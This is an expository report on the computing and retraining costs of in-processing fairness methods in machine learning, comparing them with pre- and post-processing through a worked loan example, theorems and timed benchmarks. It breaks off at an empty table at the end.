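# Computing and retraining costs of in-processing fairness methods, and their effect on adoption

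## What in-processing fairness methods are and what is claimed about their cost

Algorithmic fairness is a field of machine learning research about models whose predictions treat some groups of people worse than others. Lenders, employers, hospitals and courts use predictions from machine learning models, and a model trained on past decisions can repeat the discrimination in those decisions. In-processing methods are one family of remedies, which change how the model is trained. Ordinary training looks only for good predictions, while in-processing also tries to keep the difference between groups small. Researchers have published more work on in-processing than on any other kind of remedy. Many of them also say that organisations hesitate to use it because it takes more computing than ordinary training and because the model must be retrained whenever the organisation changes its definition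 of fairness.

### Measuring fairness in a loan model

Suppose a lender fits a model to its past loans and uses it to predict whether each new applicant will repay, based on features such as income and length of employment. Y is 1 for an applicant who would repay and 0 for one who would default. Ŷ is the lender's decision, 1 to approve and 0 to refuse. The sensitive attribute, A, is a characteristic such as sex, race or age that defines the groups the lender should treat fairly. In this example there are two groups, A = 0 and A = 1. Deleting A from the data does not ensure fair treatment, because A can often be predicted from other features, as Hardt, Price and Srebro pointed out in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016).

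Suppose the model's decisions on 200 applicants come out like this (the figures are invented):

| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Would repay | 60 | 40 |
| Approved, of those who would repay | 48 (80%) | 24 (60%) |
| Approved, of those who would default | 12 (30%) | 6 (10%) |
| Approved in all | 60 | 30 |

A fairness definition is a measurable condition on rates like these. Demographic parity requires the same approval rate in each group:

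P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

The loan model approves 60% of one group and 30% of the other, so it misses the condition by 30 percentage points. Equal opportunity concerns only the applicants who would repay, and requires the lender to approve the same share of them in each group (the true positive rate):

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 1)

Here the gap is 20 points, 80% against 60%. Equalized odds adds the same requirement for applicants who would default, whose approval rate is the false positive rate:

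P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = 1), for y = 0 and y = 1

The model fails on both counts, by 20 points each. Exact equality is rare in practice, so researchers report the size of the gap. They commonly treat a demographic parity gap under 10 points as broadly acceptable, though Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, cautions that this threshold is not a binding legal standard in any of the study's eight evaluations.

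Hardt and colleagues proposed equal opportunity and equalized odds because they thought demographic parity was seriously flawed. Demographic parity allows a lender to choose carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as it approves the same percentage of each. It also rules out a perfect model when the groups repay at different rates. If 60 applicants in group 0 and 40 in an equally large group 1 would repay, a lender who approved exactly those applicants would violate demographic parity.

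Equalized odds and demographic parity require different decisions. If the lender approved 80% of future repayers and 30% of future defaulters in both groups, equalized odds would hold, but the lender would approve 60 applicants from one group and 50 from the other, leaving a demographic parity gap of 10 points. A lender who switches definitions therefore cannot assume that the existing model will satisfy the new one, and much of the argument about cost starts from that fact.

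### Where a remedy can intervene

Pre-processing changes the training data and then trains an ordinary model on it. One early technique weights each past loan by the borrower's group and the loan's outcome, so that repaid loans from the disadvantaged group count for more. The lender needs training data with group labels and has to train a model on the altered data, but doesn't have to change the training code.

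In-processing changes the training objective or algorithm, so the lender must be able to edit the training code as well as have the data and labels. In adversarial debiasing, for example, a second model learns to predict each applicant's group from the loan model's output, and training penalizes the loan model whenever that prediction is correct.

Post-processing leaves the trained model alone and adjusts its outputs. The lender might keep the credit score and set a lower approval threshold for group 1. Hardt and colleagues designed their correction this way to avoid changing "a possibly complex training pipeline". Once fitted, the correction requires only the score and the applicant's group. The group can be difficult to obtain, since a lender often cannot ask for an applicant's ethnicity before scoring the application. In-processing generally avoids this problem because it uses the group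 labels during training, and the finished model can work from the other features alone.

What a team can access often determines which type of fairness method it uses, before anyone compares results. *AI Fairness* (Mahoney, Varshney and Hind, 2020), a short book about the software library AI Fairness 360, recommends, as a rule of thumb, pre-processing if you can modify the data, in-processing if you can change the learning procedure, and post-processing if you must treat the model as a black box. Narla observes that production teams often have to treat the model as a black box, because a vendor retrains it on its own schedule or an online service returns only predictions.

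### The training objective and the trade-off curve

Many in-processing methods work by adding a term to the quantity that training minimises. Ţifrea, Lahoti and colleagues (2024), in *FRAPPÉ*, give the general form, which in slightly simplified notation is:

(1/n) Σ L_pred(xᵢ, yᵢ; θ) + λ · L_fair(θ)

The symbol θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. L_pred is the prediction loss averaged over n past loans, and it grows as predictions get worse. L_fair is the fairness penalty, computed on records that carry group labels. For demographic parity, it could be the approval gap. The weight λ sets how much the fairness penalty counts relative to the prediction loss. When λ = 0, the formula describes ordinary training, which produces the base model.

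The loan model in the table makes 46 mistakes on 200 applicants, an error rate of 0.23, with an approval gap of 0.30. Imagine a rival model with more errors, 0.26, and a gap of only 0.05. With λ = 0.1 the totals are 0.260 for the first model and 0.265 for the rival, so training prefers the first. With λ = 0.2 they are 0.29 and 0.27, and the rival wins. (Real training usually replaces these counts with smooth approximations, because most algorithms need to calculate in which direction a small change of the parameters would help.)

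Other methods set a limit instead of a weight. They minimise the prediction loss while keeping the gap no larger than a permitted value δ. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (Sakata and Fukuchi, 2026) treats the two forms together because in both, the trained model fits the one value, λ or δ, chosen before training. This value is the trade-off level.

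A lender who wants to see how much accuracy it would lose by being fairer has to train at several levels, because each run produces one model and therefore one point on a chart of accuracy against unfairness. Sakata and Fukuchi define the trade-off curve, or Pareto frontier, in the standard way, as the points that no other model dominates. One model dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and strictly better on one. A lender who doesn't need the curve still usually has to train more than once with a penalty, because nobody knows beforehand which λ will reduce the gap to, say, 5 points. *The Role of Uncertainty in Assessing the Fairness of Machine Learning Models* (2026) notes that with fairness methods in general, whoever selects the model has to choose this setting along with the other tuning parameters.

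### How much of the research is in-processing

The standard count of publications on bias mitigation comes from *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Hort, Chen and colleagues, 2022). Of the 341 publications collected, 212 used in-processing, 123 pre-processing and 56 post-processing. These figures add up to more than 341 because 47 publications covered methods at more than one stage. Later papers, including *FRAPPÉ*, sometimes cite these counts of publications as counts of methods. The search ended in July 2022 and covered only classification with tabular data, like that in the loan example, so it leaves out methods made solely for images or text.

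In-processing attracts this attention partly because it performs well. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), an overview of the field, says it typically gives the best trade-off between fairness and usefulness, since training optimizes for both at once. It is also flexible, because in principle L_fair can be any fairness definition that can be expressed as a number.

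This is weak evidence of how widely the methods are used. Only 137 of the 341 publications had a method that another publication used for comparison, and Hort and colleagues found source code for 192. In March 2023, they also checked the fairness toolkits, which are software libraries that measure unfairness and offer methods to reduce it. AI Fairness 360 implemented 13 methods and Fairlearn four. A researcher can publish an in-processing method after testing it on two or three public datasets, and Hort and colleagues warn that such results might not transfer to real applications.

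### The claim about retraining

Ţifrea and colleagues, who worked at ETH Zurich and Google DeepMind, write that changing any part of the fairness setting (the fairness definition, the set of sensitive attributes or the desired trade-off) requires "retraining the entire prediction model from scratch". They add that "these challenges are often cited as important obstacles" to the broad adoption of fairness methods.

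In this passage, "these" refers to retraining as well as the need for access to the training pipeline and data, large computing costs, and methods that suit only one family of models. The passage therefore does not attribute low adoption to retraining alone. It cites two papers for the obstacles. Veale and Binns (2017) proposes ways to reduce discrimination without collecting sensitive data, and Holstein et al. (2019) reports interviews with and a survey of practitioners. Whether the two papers support the statement has to be judged from the interview evidence.

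Sakata and Fukuchi similarly call full retraining, which means fitting all of a model's parameters again, "a significant barrier to flexible deployment". They give the example of a company that faces stricter fairness guidelines some months after launching a large language model, and argue that retraining the whole network to change one setting would be infeasible. The example is hypothetical, and its model is far larger than those most lenders use for credit decisions. At a much smaller scale, *You Only Debias Once* (2025) reports that training 100 separate models, each for a different trade-off level, took 425 seconds on a tabular dataset called ACS-E, or a little over four seconds per model.

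All three papers describe the retraining problem to motivate a method that avoids it. Ţifrea and colleagues, for instance, fit a small correction on top of a finished base model. The complaint may well be right, but the evidence for it has to come from elsewhere. In-processing also doesn't require full retraining under every definition. In *Modeling Techniques for Machine Learning Fairness*, Wan, Zha and colleagues (2021) include some forms of fine-tuning, where a team adjusts the internal representations of a pretrained model and avoids the effort of training it again.

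### Four different costs

In this literature, "cost" often means lost accuracy. Narla defines "accuracy cost" as the accuracy of the original model minus that of the corrected one. *Contextual Fairness-Aware Practices in ML* (Parziale, Voria and colleagues, 2025) offers a "cost-effective" evaluation in which the cost is a loss of predictive performance. Neither measure includes machine time or wages. From here on, this report uses "cost" to mean computing and labour unless it specifies lost accuracy.

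Even in that narrower sense, the claim combines several problems. Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning*, say in a single sentence that in-processing can be computationally demanding, specific to one model and hard to integrate into the pipeline. A faster computer would help only with the computational demands.

The most direct overhead is the extra computation in a single training run. The computer has to evaluate the fairness penalty as well as the prediction loss, and adversarial methods train a second model alongside the first. If an ordinary run takes time T, a run with the fairness method takes r × T, where r depends on the method and the data.

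Tracing a trade-off curve multiplies this computing time by the number of levels, k. With T at ten minutes, r at 2 and k at 20, the lender's curve takes 400 minutes, which fits into a night. With T at two weeks, it takes 80 weeks. Running the jobs in parallel shortens the wait but does not reduce the total machine time. Some of this computing is not specific to fairness methods, since teams also train ordinary models many times to tune them.

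A change in the fairness requirements can also force repeat runs. If the lender's lawyers ask for equalized odds in place of demographic parity, or add age to the sensitive attributes, the old curve no longer applies, and in the worst case the lender must repeat the full k × r × T computation. How much this matters depends on how often such changes happen and how soon they must take effect. A lender that must comply next week can't wait for a scheduled refit, but one that refits its model every quarter on new loans may be able to include the change in the next run, which reduces the extra computation to the overhead and any search over λ that the change requires.

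The engineering work and access that a method requires do not depend on T. Someone has to write the penalty into the training code, bring group labels into a system that may never have held them, test the result and maintain it. MinDiff, a penalty method available for Google's TensorFlow library, cannot be applied directly to random forests because they do not learn by following gradients, so a lender that uses a random forest would have to replace its model first. Sometimes a user lacks the access needed to apply a method. Ţifrea and colleagues give the example of AutoML platforms, which build a model automatically and give the customer little or no control over the training objective.

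The size of these expenses does not by itself show whether they keep organisations from using in-processing. A bank under pressure from a regulator may readily pay a large computing bill, while another lender whose model trains in seconds may never run the method because it does not know which group its applicants belong to. Hort and colleagues report that this information is often unavailable in practice.

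## Mathematical arguments on when a new fairness setting needs a new model

In-processing training tries to find the parameters that minimise the sum of prediction loss and a fairness penalty. Changing the penalty or its weight changes this sum, so the parameters that minimised the old sum usually don't minimise the new one. The complaint about retraining is based on this fact, which even a one-parameter model can show.

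### A model with one parameter

Call the parameter t and let the prediction loss be (t − 2)², so that ordinary training gives t = 2. Suppose the model treats men and women alike at t = 0, which makes the penalty for sex t², and treats old and young alike at t = 1, which makes the penalty for age (t − 1)². With weight w on the penalty, training for sex minimises

(t − 2)² + w · t²

The slope of this curve is 2(t − 2) + 2wt, which is zero at t = 2/(1 + w). The same steps for age give t = (2 + w)/(1 + w).

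| Penalty weight w | Best t for sex | Best t for age |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1.25 |

A lender that trained for fairness by sex with w = 1 has a model with t = 1. If it raises the weight to 3, it needs t = 0.5. If it instead keeps w = 1 but switches to age, it needs t = 1.5. The lender can't work out either new value from t = 1 alone. It needs the prediction loss again, and for a real model, which has many parameters and usually no formula for the minimum, that means going back to the training data.

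Real classifiers change in the same way. *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2026) reports results on COMPAS, a dataset used to predict whether criminal defendants will reoffend. At a penalty weight of 0.3, accuracy was 0.678 instead of 0.681, and the demographic parity gap was 0.132 instead of 0.171. On another dataset, the error rate rose gradually and the gap shrank as the weight increased.

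### Starting from the old weights

A new optimum means that the model has to train further, but not necessarily from scratch. Gradient descent can begin anywhere, and starting from the old solution is called a warm start. In the example, suppose each training step moves t by 0.1 times the slope. With w = 3, every step then cuts the distance to the optimum to a fifth of what it was. Starting from the old model at t = 1, three steps bring t within 0.01 of the new optimum. The base model at t = 2 needs four steps, and an arbitrary start at t = 10 needs five. The warm start saves only one or two steps here because the early steps from a distant start cover most of the distance.

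Statisticians have long used warm starts to trace whole curves of solutions. *On the performance of algorithms for the minimization of ℓ₁-penalized functionals* (2007) describes solving a sparse regression for a series of penalty weights, using each solution as the starting point for the next. That problem is convex, meaning roughly that the loss surface has a single valley, so the starting point affects only the time taken. A neural network's loss surface has many valleys, so a network that starts from old weights can settle in a different one from a freshly trained network, and there is no mathematical guarantee that the result will be as good.

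The fairness literature has some examples of warm starts, though they concern a single fairness setting. *Wasserstein Fair Classification* (2019) starts its penalised training from an already fitted ordinary logistic regression, and still allows up to 80,000 further steps. *Projected Boosting with Fairness Constraints* (2026) trains a model in rounds and reuses the solver's values from the previous round. This reduces the number of solver iterations, but the paper claims no further theoretical benefit. Experiments are needed to measure how much computation a warm start saves when a lender changes its fairness definition or sensitive attributes.

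### Penalties

At each step, a penalty method calculates the combined loss on a batch of past loans and changes every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it. Training repeats this thousands of times. The fairness definition determines which loans the penalty includes, the sensitive attribute determines how to divide them into groups, and λ determines how much the penalty counts toward the combined loss. All three affect every step, so nobody can isolate their effect on the parameters after training.

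Google's MinDiff penalises the distance between two groups' score distributions. Comparing whole distributions can reveal differences that averages miss. If one group has scores of 0.3 and 0.7 and the other has 0.5 and 0.5, the averages are equal, but a lender with a threshold of 0.6 would approve half of the first group and nobody in the second. *Wasserstein Fair Classification* uses a related penalty, based on how far each group's scores would have to move to match a common distribution.

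Finding a suitable weight takes repeated runs. That paper tried nine penalty weights from 0.01 to 100, two values of a second coefficient and four step sizes, for 72 combinations, not counting the settings for the common distribution. Training can also fail at some weights. In *FairALM* (2020), which trained models on photographs of celebrities, training with a standard squared penalty was "quite unstable" and failed to converge when the weight exceeded 1.

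A lender with a single target gap can search by training fewer models. *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* (2024) describes a search that starts with an interval of possible weights, trains a model at the midpoint and tests on separate data whether it meets the fairness conditions. If it does, the search continues in the lower half, since a smaller weight might be enough. Seven halvings require training seven models and narrow the interval to less than 1% of its original width.

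### Explicit constraints

The best-known constraint method comes from Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2015), in *Fairness Constraints*. They minimise the ordinary loss L(θ) subject to

−c ≤ (1/N) Σ (zᵢ − z̄) · d(xᵢ; θ) ≤ c

Here zᵢ is the applicant's sensitive attribute, z̄ is its average, and d is the applicant's signed distance from the line between approval and refusal. The middle expression is the covariance between the attribute and that distance, which is positive if group 1 tends to be further on the approval side. The limit c is the trade-off level, and each sensitive attribute can have its own limit.

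Zafar and colleagues chose covariance because using the approval gap itself would make the problem non-convex. With covariance, training a logistic regression or support vector machine remains convex, so a solver can reliably find the best solution. But covariance is only a proxy for the gap. The two groups with equal average scores in the MinDiff example would pass this kind of test and still have different approval rates.

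They also note that the constraint can be rewritten as a penalty, with a multiplier in the role of λ. A tighter limit therefore moves the optimum just as a larger weight does, unless the old model's covariance was already within the new limit. In that case, the old model is still the best one and the lender can keep it.

A second version of the method instead minimises the covariance while letting the loss exceed the unconstrained classifier's by at most a fraction γ. The lender has to train the unconstrained classifier first to know its loss, so this version takes at least two training runs.

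### Adversarial training

*Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell, 2018) proposed the standard form of adversarial debiasing. At each step, the loan model scores a batch of applicants and the second model, the adversary, predicts each applicant's group from the score. Training then adjusts the adversary's parameters to improve its predictions, and the loan model's parameters to lower its own prediction loss and raise the adversary's. It also removes from the loan model's ordinary update any part that would help the adversary.

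For demographic parity, the adversary receives only the score. For equalized odds, it also receives the true outcome, so the score helps it only if scores differ between groups among people with the same outcome. Switching between these definitions therefore changes the adversary's input, and a new sensitive attribute changes what it has to predict. In either case the lender needs a new adversary, although training can start from the old loan model. A new trade-off level changes only how strongly the loan model is trained against the adversary, so training can resume with both existing networks.

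### The reductions method

Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, turned fair training into a series of ordinary training runs. Their method needs only a learner that accepts a weight for each training example, such as logistic regression or boosted trees, and it doesn't change that learner's code. It works like a game between one player who picks models and another who raises the price of breaking the fairness constraints:

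1. Give every constraint the same multiplier. At this stage the multipliers cancel out, so the first model is the ordinary one.
2. Convert the multipliers into costs of approving and refusing each past applicant, and train the learner on data weighted by those costs.
3. Combine all the models so far into a lottery, which picks one of them at random for each decision.
4. Check how much either player could still gain by changing strategy, and stop if the gain is below a tolerance ν.
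5. Otherwise raise the multipliers on the constraints that the latest model violates, and return to step 2.

In the loan example, with two equally large groups, suppose the net multipliers are 0.1 for group 0, which has too many approvals, and −0.1 for group 1. The formula for demographic parity then adds 0.2 to the cost of approving anyone in group 0 and subtracts 0.2 in group 1. In group 0, a past borrower who repaid gets weight 0.8 and one who defaulted gets 1.2. In group 1, the one who repaid gets 1.2 and the one who defaulted gets 0.8. If the multipliers grow to 0.6 and −0.6, approving a repayer from group 0 costs 1.2 and refusing costs 1. The method therefore relabels that loan as a refusal, with weight 0.2.

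Agarwal and colleagues prove an upper limit on the number of iterations. For demographic parity with |A| groups it is

16 · B² · ln(2|A| + 1) / ν²

where B is a cap on the sum of the multipliers. Equalized odds replaces 2|A| with 4|A|, which raises the limit by about 37% for two groups. With two groups, B = 10 and ν = 0.01, demographic parity could take up to 26 million iterations. Even then, the proof allows each group's approval rate in the training data to differ from the overall rate by 0.102 more than the lender specified. A larger B would tighten this, at the price of more iterations.

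The software stops far sooner than the proven limit. Fairlearn's default limit is 50 iterations, according to the copy of its documentation at Tessl, and the AIF360 documentation gives the same default for its version. The published algorithm calls the learner twice per iteration, once for the next model and once for the stopping check, so 50 iterations mean up to 100 ordinary fits. The proven limit is therefore of little use for predicting how much computing a run will need, and a run that stops at 50 iterations may not have reached the accuracy the theorem guarantees.

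In this method, each new tolerance for unfairness requires another run of the whole algorithm, and Agarwal and colleagues produced their own trade-off curves this way. They also describe a shortcut for simple cases. With two groups and demographic parity, the multipliers reduce to a single number, so a lender can try 20 values with 20 ordinary fits and choose among the resulting models. With four groups, the search has three dimensions for demographic parity and six for equalized odds. At ten values per dimension, demographic parity would take a thousand fits and equalized odds a million. They call both searches "prohibitively costly".

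### How many runs a search takes

Suppose a lender wants to compare three fairness definitions for two sets of sensitive attributes, sex alone and sex with race. It tries eight trade-off levels for each and repeats every run with ten random seeds, to tell real differences from luck:

3 × 2 × 8 × 10 = 480 runs

*Decision-centric fairness* (2025) used many more than eight levels, training neural networks at 20 penalty weights for each of two approaches. To save work, it tuned the other settings only once, for the model without a penalty, and reused them at every weight. At its default limit, the reductions method could require 48,000 fits of the ordinary learner for 480 runs.

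How long 480 runs take depends on the model. *You Only Debias Once* reported about four seconds per model for a tabular dataset, which would put 480 runs at about 34 minutes. If each run took two weeks, the total would be more than 18 years of machine time.

Most lenders would not need all of these runs. Once the lawyers have settled the definition and the attributes, 80 runs are left, and a halving search with one seed could reduce them to about seven. If the lender later adds a fourth definition, repeating the full comparison for it would take 160 new runs, and adding a third set of attributes would take 240. These figures assume that no run benefits from an earlier one, so they would fall if warm starts worked well.

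### Groups that intersect

Adding an attribute also multiplies the number of groups. A lender that considers two sexes and five racial categories has ten combined groups, and adding four age bands makes 40. Checking the combinations matters because a model can look fair on each attribute separately but treat a combined group unfairly. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a classifier that approves only black men and white women. If the four combinations are equally common, it approves half of each sex and half of each race, but no black women. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), in later experiments, common remedies, including adversarial debiasing and post-processing, often satisfied fairness conditions on single attributes but substantially violated them for combined groups.

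A computer can calculate approval rates for 40 groups, but d yes-or-no attributes produce 2ᵈ combinations, or 262,144 for 18 attributes, and listing them all soon becomes impractical. An auditor who wants to find an unfairly treated subgroup without listing every combination has to search for a rule over the sensitive attributes, such as "black and female", that picks out people with an unusual approval rate. Kearns and colleagues proved that this search is equivalent to training a classifier to predict the lender's decisions from those attributes. That task, known as weak agnostic learning, is computationally hard in the worst case even for simple kinds of rule, so there is probably no fast method that always succeeds.

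The equivalence also gives some reason for optimism, because people routinely train classifiers successfully on problems that are hard in the worst case. Kearns and colleagues used simple regressions as auditors on a dataset about communities and crime, and trained classifiers with approximately equal false positive rates across every group that a linear rule on 18 attributes could define. A lender that uses post-processing and wants the same assurance has to search the same subgroups, so the hardness is not specific to in-processing.

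### When new thresholds are enough

The main argument against retraining applies to models that produce a risk score. Let R be the true probability that an applicant repays, given all the features and the group. R contains everything the features reveal about repayment, so a lender can use R, the group and, if necessary, random choice to match any classifier's approval rates for repayers and defaulters in each group. Hardt and colleagues use this to prove that the best fair classifier needs no other information about the applicant. The proof covers every fairness definition that depends only on the decision, the outcome and the group, including demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds.

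Real lenders have only an estimate of R. For equalized odds and equal opportunity, Theorem 4.5 of the same paper limits the damage:

expected loss ≤ best possible fair loss + 2√2 · d

The quantity d is the difference between the share of people whose estimated score exceeds a threshold and the share whose true probability does. It is taken at its largest, over all thresholds and among repayers or defaulters in any group. If d is 0.01 and the loss is the error rate, the lender gives up at most 2.8 percentage points of accuracy. If d is 0.05, the limit is 14 points, which is a weak guarantee. A lender also can't calculate d, because it never observes the true probabilities.

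For demographic parity the thresholds have a simple formula. Approving someone with repayment probability R produces an error with probability 1 − R, and refusing produces one with probability R, so approval adds 1 − 2R expected errors. Let s be the number of errors, as a share of all applicants, that the lender would accept to reduce the gap by one unit, and let p₀ and p₁ be the two groups' shares of the applicants. One more approval in a small group changes that group's rate by more, so it is worth more. The thresholds, which Sakata and Fukuchi give in terms of log-odds, work out as

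group 0: ½ + s/(2p₀)  group 1: ½ − s/(2p₁)

if group 1 is the one with fewer approvals. With equal groups and s = 0.1, the lender approves people in group 0 above 0.6 and people in group 1 above 0.4. If group 1 makes up only a fifth of the applicants, the thresholds are about 0.56 and 0.25.

In these formulas, s is the penalty weight λ when the penalty equals the approval gap. Here it affects only two thresholds, whereas in-processing spreads its effect over all the model's parameters. To meet a new limit on the gap, a computer searches for s by repeated halving, using the stored scores. Sakata and Fukuchi estimate that this takes about log n passes over n scores, or about 20 passes for a million applicants. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (2026) proves that every classifier on the ideal trade-off curve has this threshold form, for demographic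 parity and equal opportunity. *Fairness guarantee in multi-class classification* (2021) extends the approach to more than two outcomes, with ordinary models fitted once and then calibrated to the chosen fairness level on unlabelled data.

Changing the thresholds can also accommodate a new fairness definition. Hardt and colleagues calculated thresholds for four racial groups under several rules, using FICO scores, the credit scores most American lenders use, without refitting them. They assumed that lending to someone who defaults costs about 4.6 times as much as refusing someone who would have repaid. Equal opportunity kept 92.8% of the maximum profit, equalized odds 80.2% and demographic parity 69.8%. Equalized odds sometimes required a random choice between two thresholds for applicants with middling scores, which a lender might find difficult to defend to a customer.

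This approach would reduce the 480 training runs to ten, one base model for each seed, followed by 480 quick threshold searches. The base model would have to be accurate within every group the lender might later care about. A score that is accurate for men and women may be badly wrong for older applicants, in which case adding age would require at least a new calibration. The lender must also use the sensitive attribute in each decision. Zafar and colleagues point out that this would be disparate treatment, which anti-discrimination laws in many countries prohibit, and they designed their method to avoid it.

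### When thresholds fail

*Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) gives an example where correction after training fails completely. Half of all applicants repay. There is one feature X and one sensitive attribute A, each 0 or 1, and they are independent among people with the same outcome. A matches the outcome 90% of the time and X matches it 80% of the time. If ordinary training minimises the number of errors, the best yes-or-no model ignores X, approving everyone with A = 1 and refusing everyone with A = 0, for an error rate of 10%.

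This model is as unfair as possible under equalized odds. Its output is identical to the group, so a correction that uses only the output and the group can equalize the rates only by treating everyone alike, for instance by approving all applicants, which raises the error rate to 50%. Using X alone would have given the lender a fair model with an error rate of 20%, which in-processing could find but no adjustment of the finished yes-or-no model can.

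The example is compatible with the theorem of Hardt and colleagues, whose result starts from probabilities. In the same population the true probabilities of repayment are:

| | X = 0 | X = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A = 0 | 0.03 | 0.31 |
| A = 1 | 0.69 | 0.97 |

Thresholds of 0.2 for A = 0 and 0.8 for A = 1 reproduce the fair model by approving exactly the people with X = 1. The score kept the information about X that the yes-or-no output lost. *Attainability and Optimality* (2022) likewise treats the results on correcting decisions and on correcting scores as complementary.

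Woodworth and colleagues' second example, however, does affect scores. If the model may use only one feature, ordinary training again selects A, even when it fits probabilities with a squared loss. The correction can then only produce a constant prediction, with a loss of 0.25, whereas a fair model based on X would have a loss of 0.16. Which of the two positions holds therefore depends on how much information the base model retains. A flexible model trained on plenty of data probably comes close to the conditions Hardt and colleagues need, while a scorecard restricted to a few features may not.

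Restricted models don't always need retraining when the fairness setting changes. Woodworth and colleagues prove that, for linear models with squared loss, correcting the finished model works as well as training a new one if the lender accepts a weaker form of equalized odds that constrains only correlations. Ţifrea and colleagues prove a related equivalence between penalised training and adding a correction to a finished model.

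In-processing also has difficulties. Woodworth and colleagues show that finding a nearly optimal linear classifier whose decisions approximately satisfy equalized odds takes exponential time in the worst case, under a standard assumption about the hardness of certain logic problems. This applies to the first model as much as to any later one. Agarwal and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming a learner that solves each weighted task perfectly. Woodworth and colleagues propose that the lender first train a model to be roughly fair and then correct its outputs. If the gap after training is 5 points, removing it lowers accuracy by at most 5 points, and the lender can repeat the correction on new data without retraining.

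### What the theorems leave open

The theorems limit the number of iterations or prove that a good classifier exists, but they don't give running times. One call to the learner may take a second or a week, and the number of calls in practice can be far below the proven limit, so only timed comparisons, such as *Through the Data Management Lens* (Islam, Fariha and colleagues, 2022), can show how long the methods take. The theorems also provide no evidence about how organisations behave, including how often a lender's fairness requirements change, whether its lawyers would permit different thresholds for different races, or whether anyone there has considered in-processing and rejected it because of the computing cost.

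## Timed benchmarks of fair training and what the extra time buys

Most of the evidence on how long fair training takes comes from two comparisons. In both, post-processing was usually quick and some in-processing methods were slow. Their results differ on whether the slower methods produce more accurate models. This matters for adoption because a lender has little reason to pay for extra computing that doesn't improve its model.

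### Thirteen methods on a small computer

Islam and colleagues tested 18 variants of 13 methods, of which five were pre-processing, five in-processing and three post-processing. The in-processing methods included the covariance constraint of Zafar and colleagues, adversarial debiasing, and the method of Kearns and colleagues for intersecting groups. They ran every test on one core of a laptop-class processor, with 8 GB of memory.

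The timing experiments used Adult, a dataset of American census records from 1994, to predict whether someone earns over $50,000. The number of rows ranged from 100 to 31,000, and the number of attributes from two to ten. Each method's fairness overhead was the total time it spent before, during and after training, minus the time an ordinary logistic regression took.

Post-processing generally had the lowest overhead. Extra attributes did not slow it down, because these methods use only predictions, outcomes and groups. In-processing generally took longer, and its running time rose slightly more steeply with the number of rows than that of pre-processing.

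One in-processing method was an exception and ran faster than the post-processing methods for demographic parity, as did a simple pre-processing method that resamples the training data. The in-processing method trains a candidate model on part of the data, uses the rest to calculate how unfair that model could plausibly be, and returns the model only if that level of unfairness is acceptable.

As the number of attributes grew, running time rose most steeply for pre-processing. Several methods, most of which use a causal model to help repair the data, seemed to take exponentially longer. With many attributes, in-processing was usually faster than pre-processing, so a lender who avoids in-processing because of its running time could end up with a slower method.

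These timings are more useful for ranking the methods by speed than for judging the burden on a user. Islam and colleagues plot the overheads on a logarithmic scale, where a rise from 0.1 to 1 second looks the same as a rise from 10 to 100 seconds. A logistic regression on 31,000 rows typically takes a few seconds at most, so a method could take a hundred times as long and still finish within minutes.

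### Eleven thousand models on a cluster

Cruz and Hardt (2023) worked on a much larger scale in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*. They used five prediction tasks from the American Community Survey, with 0.6 to 2.3 million rows each, and MEPS, a medical survey with 49,000 rows. The sensitive attribute was race. Moritz Hardt also co-wrote the 2016 paper that proposed post-processing for equalized odds.

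The researchers combined four ordinary types of model with five fairness methods, for 20 combinations, including the ordinary models on their own. They trained 50 models with randomly chosen settings for each combination, or 1,000 per experiment. They ran the census tasks twice, once with four racial groups and once with two, and MEPS once, for a total of 11,000 models. Each job ran on one CPU core, without a GPU.

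The fitting times below are for methods paired with gradient boosting, which builds a model by adding small decision trees one after another:

| Method | Type | Time compared with ordinary gradient boosting |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds for each group | Post-processing | Slightly longer |
| Two methods that transform the data | Pre-processing | Longer, but within the same order of magnitude |
| FairGBM | In-processing | Relatively little longer |
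| Reductions, full method and grid search | In-processing | One to two orders of magnitude longer |

The reductions method is slow because it trains the ordinary learner repeatedly, for up to 50 iterations by default in Fairlearn. FairGBM builds the fairness constraints into gradient boosting itself, so it avoids repeated training runs, but it works with no other type of model. Long training times are therefore specific to certain algorithms, and a team that uses gradient boosting can train with a fairness constraint in little more time than an ordinary run takes.

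The slower method did not give better results in this comparison either. FairGBM and the full reductions method had the best trade-offs of the five fairness methods, and neither was consistently better than the other.

Training the 11,000 models took 20,526 processor hours. The median job finished in 10.3 minutes, but the mean was 112 minutes because a minority of jobs, such as those for the full reductions method, ran for a very long time. Dataset size also affected training time. The thousand models for MEPS took 31 hours in total, or under two minutes each, while the models for the four-group census tasks averaged about two hours. The reductions jobs also required 64 GB of memory, while other jobs started at 16 GB.

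For post-processing, the reported time includes fitting the base model. Finding the thresholds usually took a few seconds, and calculating scores took most of the remaining extra time.

### Conflicting results on accuracy

Islam and colleagues found that post-processing was on average 2 to 5% less accurate than pre-processing and in-processing methods that aimed at the same fairness measure. They attribute this to post-processing working late in the process and without the applicant's other attributes, which limits how well it can balance accuracy and fairness.

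On every dataset, Cruz and Hardt picked the most accurate model, set different thresholds for each group, and compared the resulting curve with all 1,000 trained models. The curve matched or beat every model at every level of fairness, within the margin of statistical error.

They attribute earlier results in favour of in-processing to two problems in how researchers had compared the methods. An invented example shows both:

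| Model | Accuracy | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|
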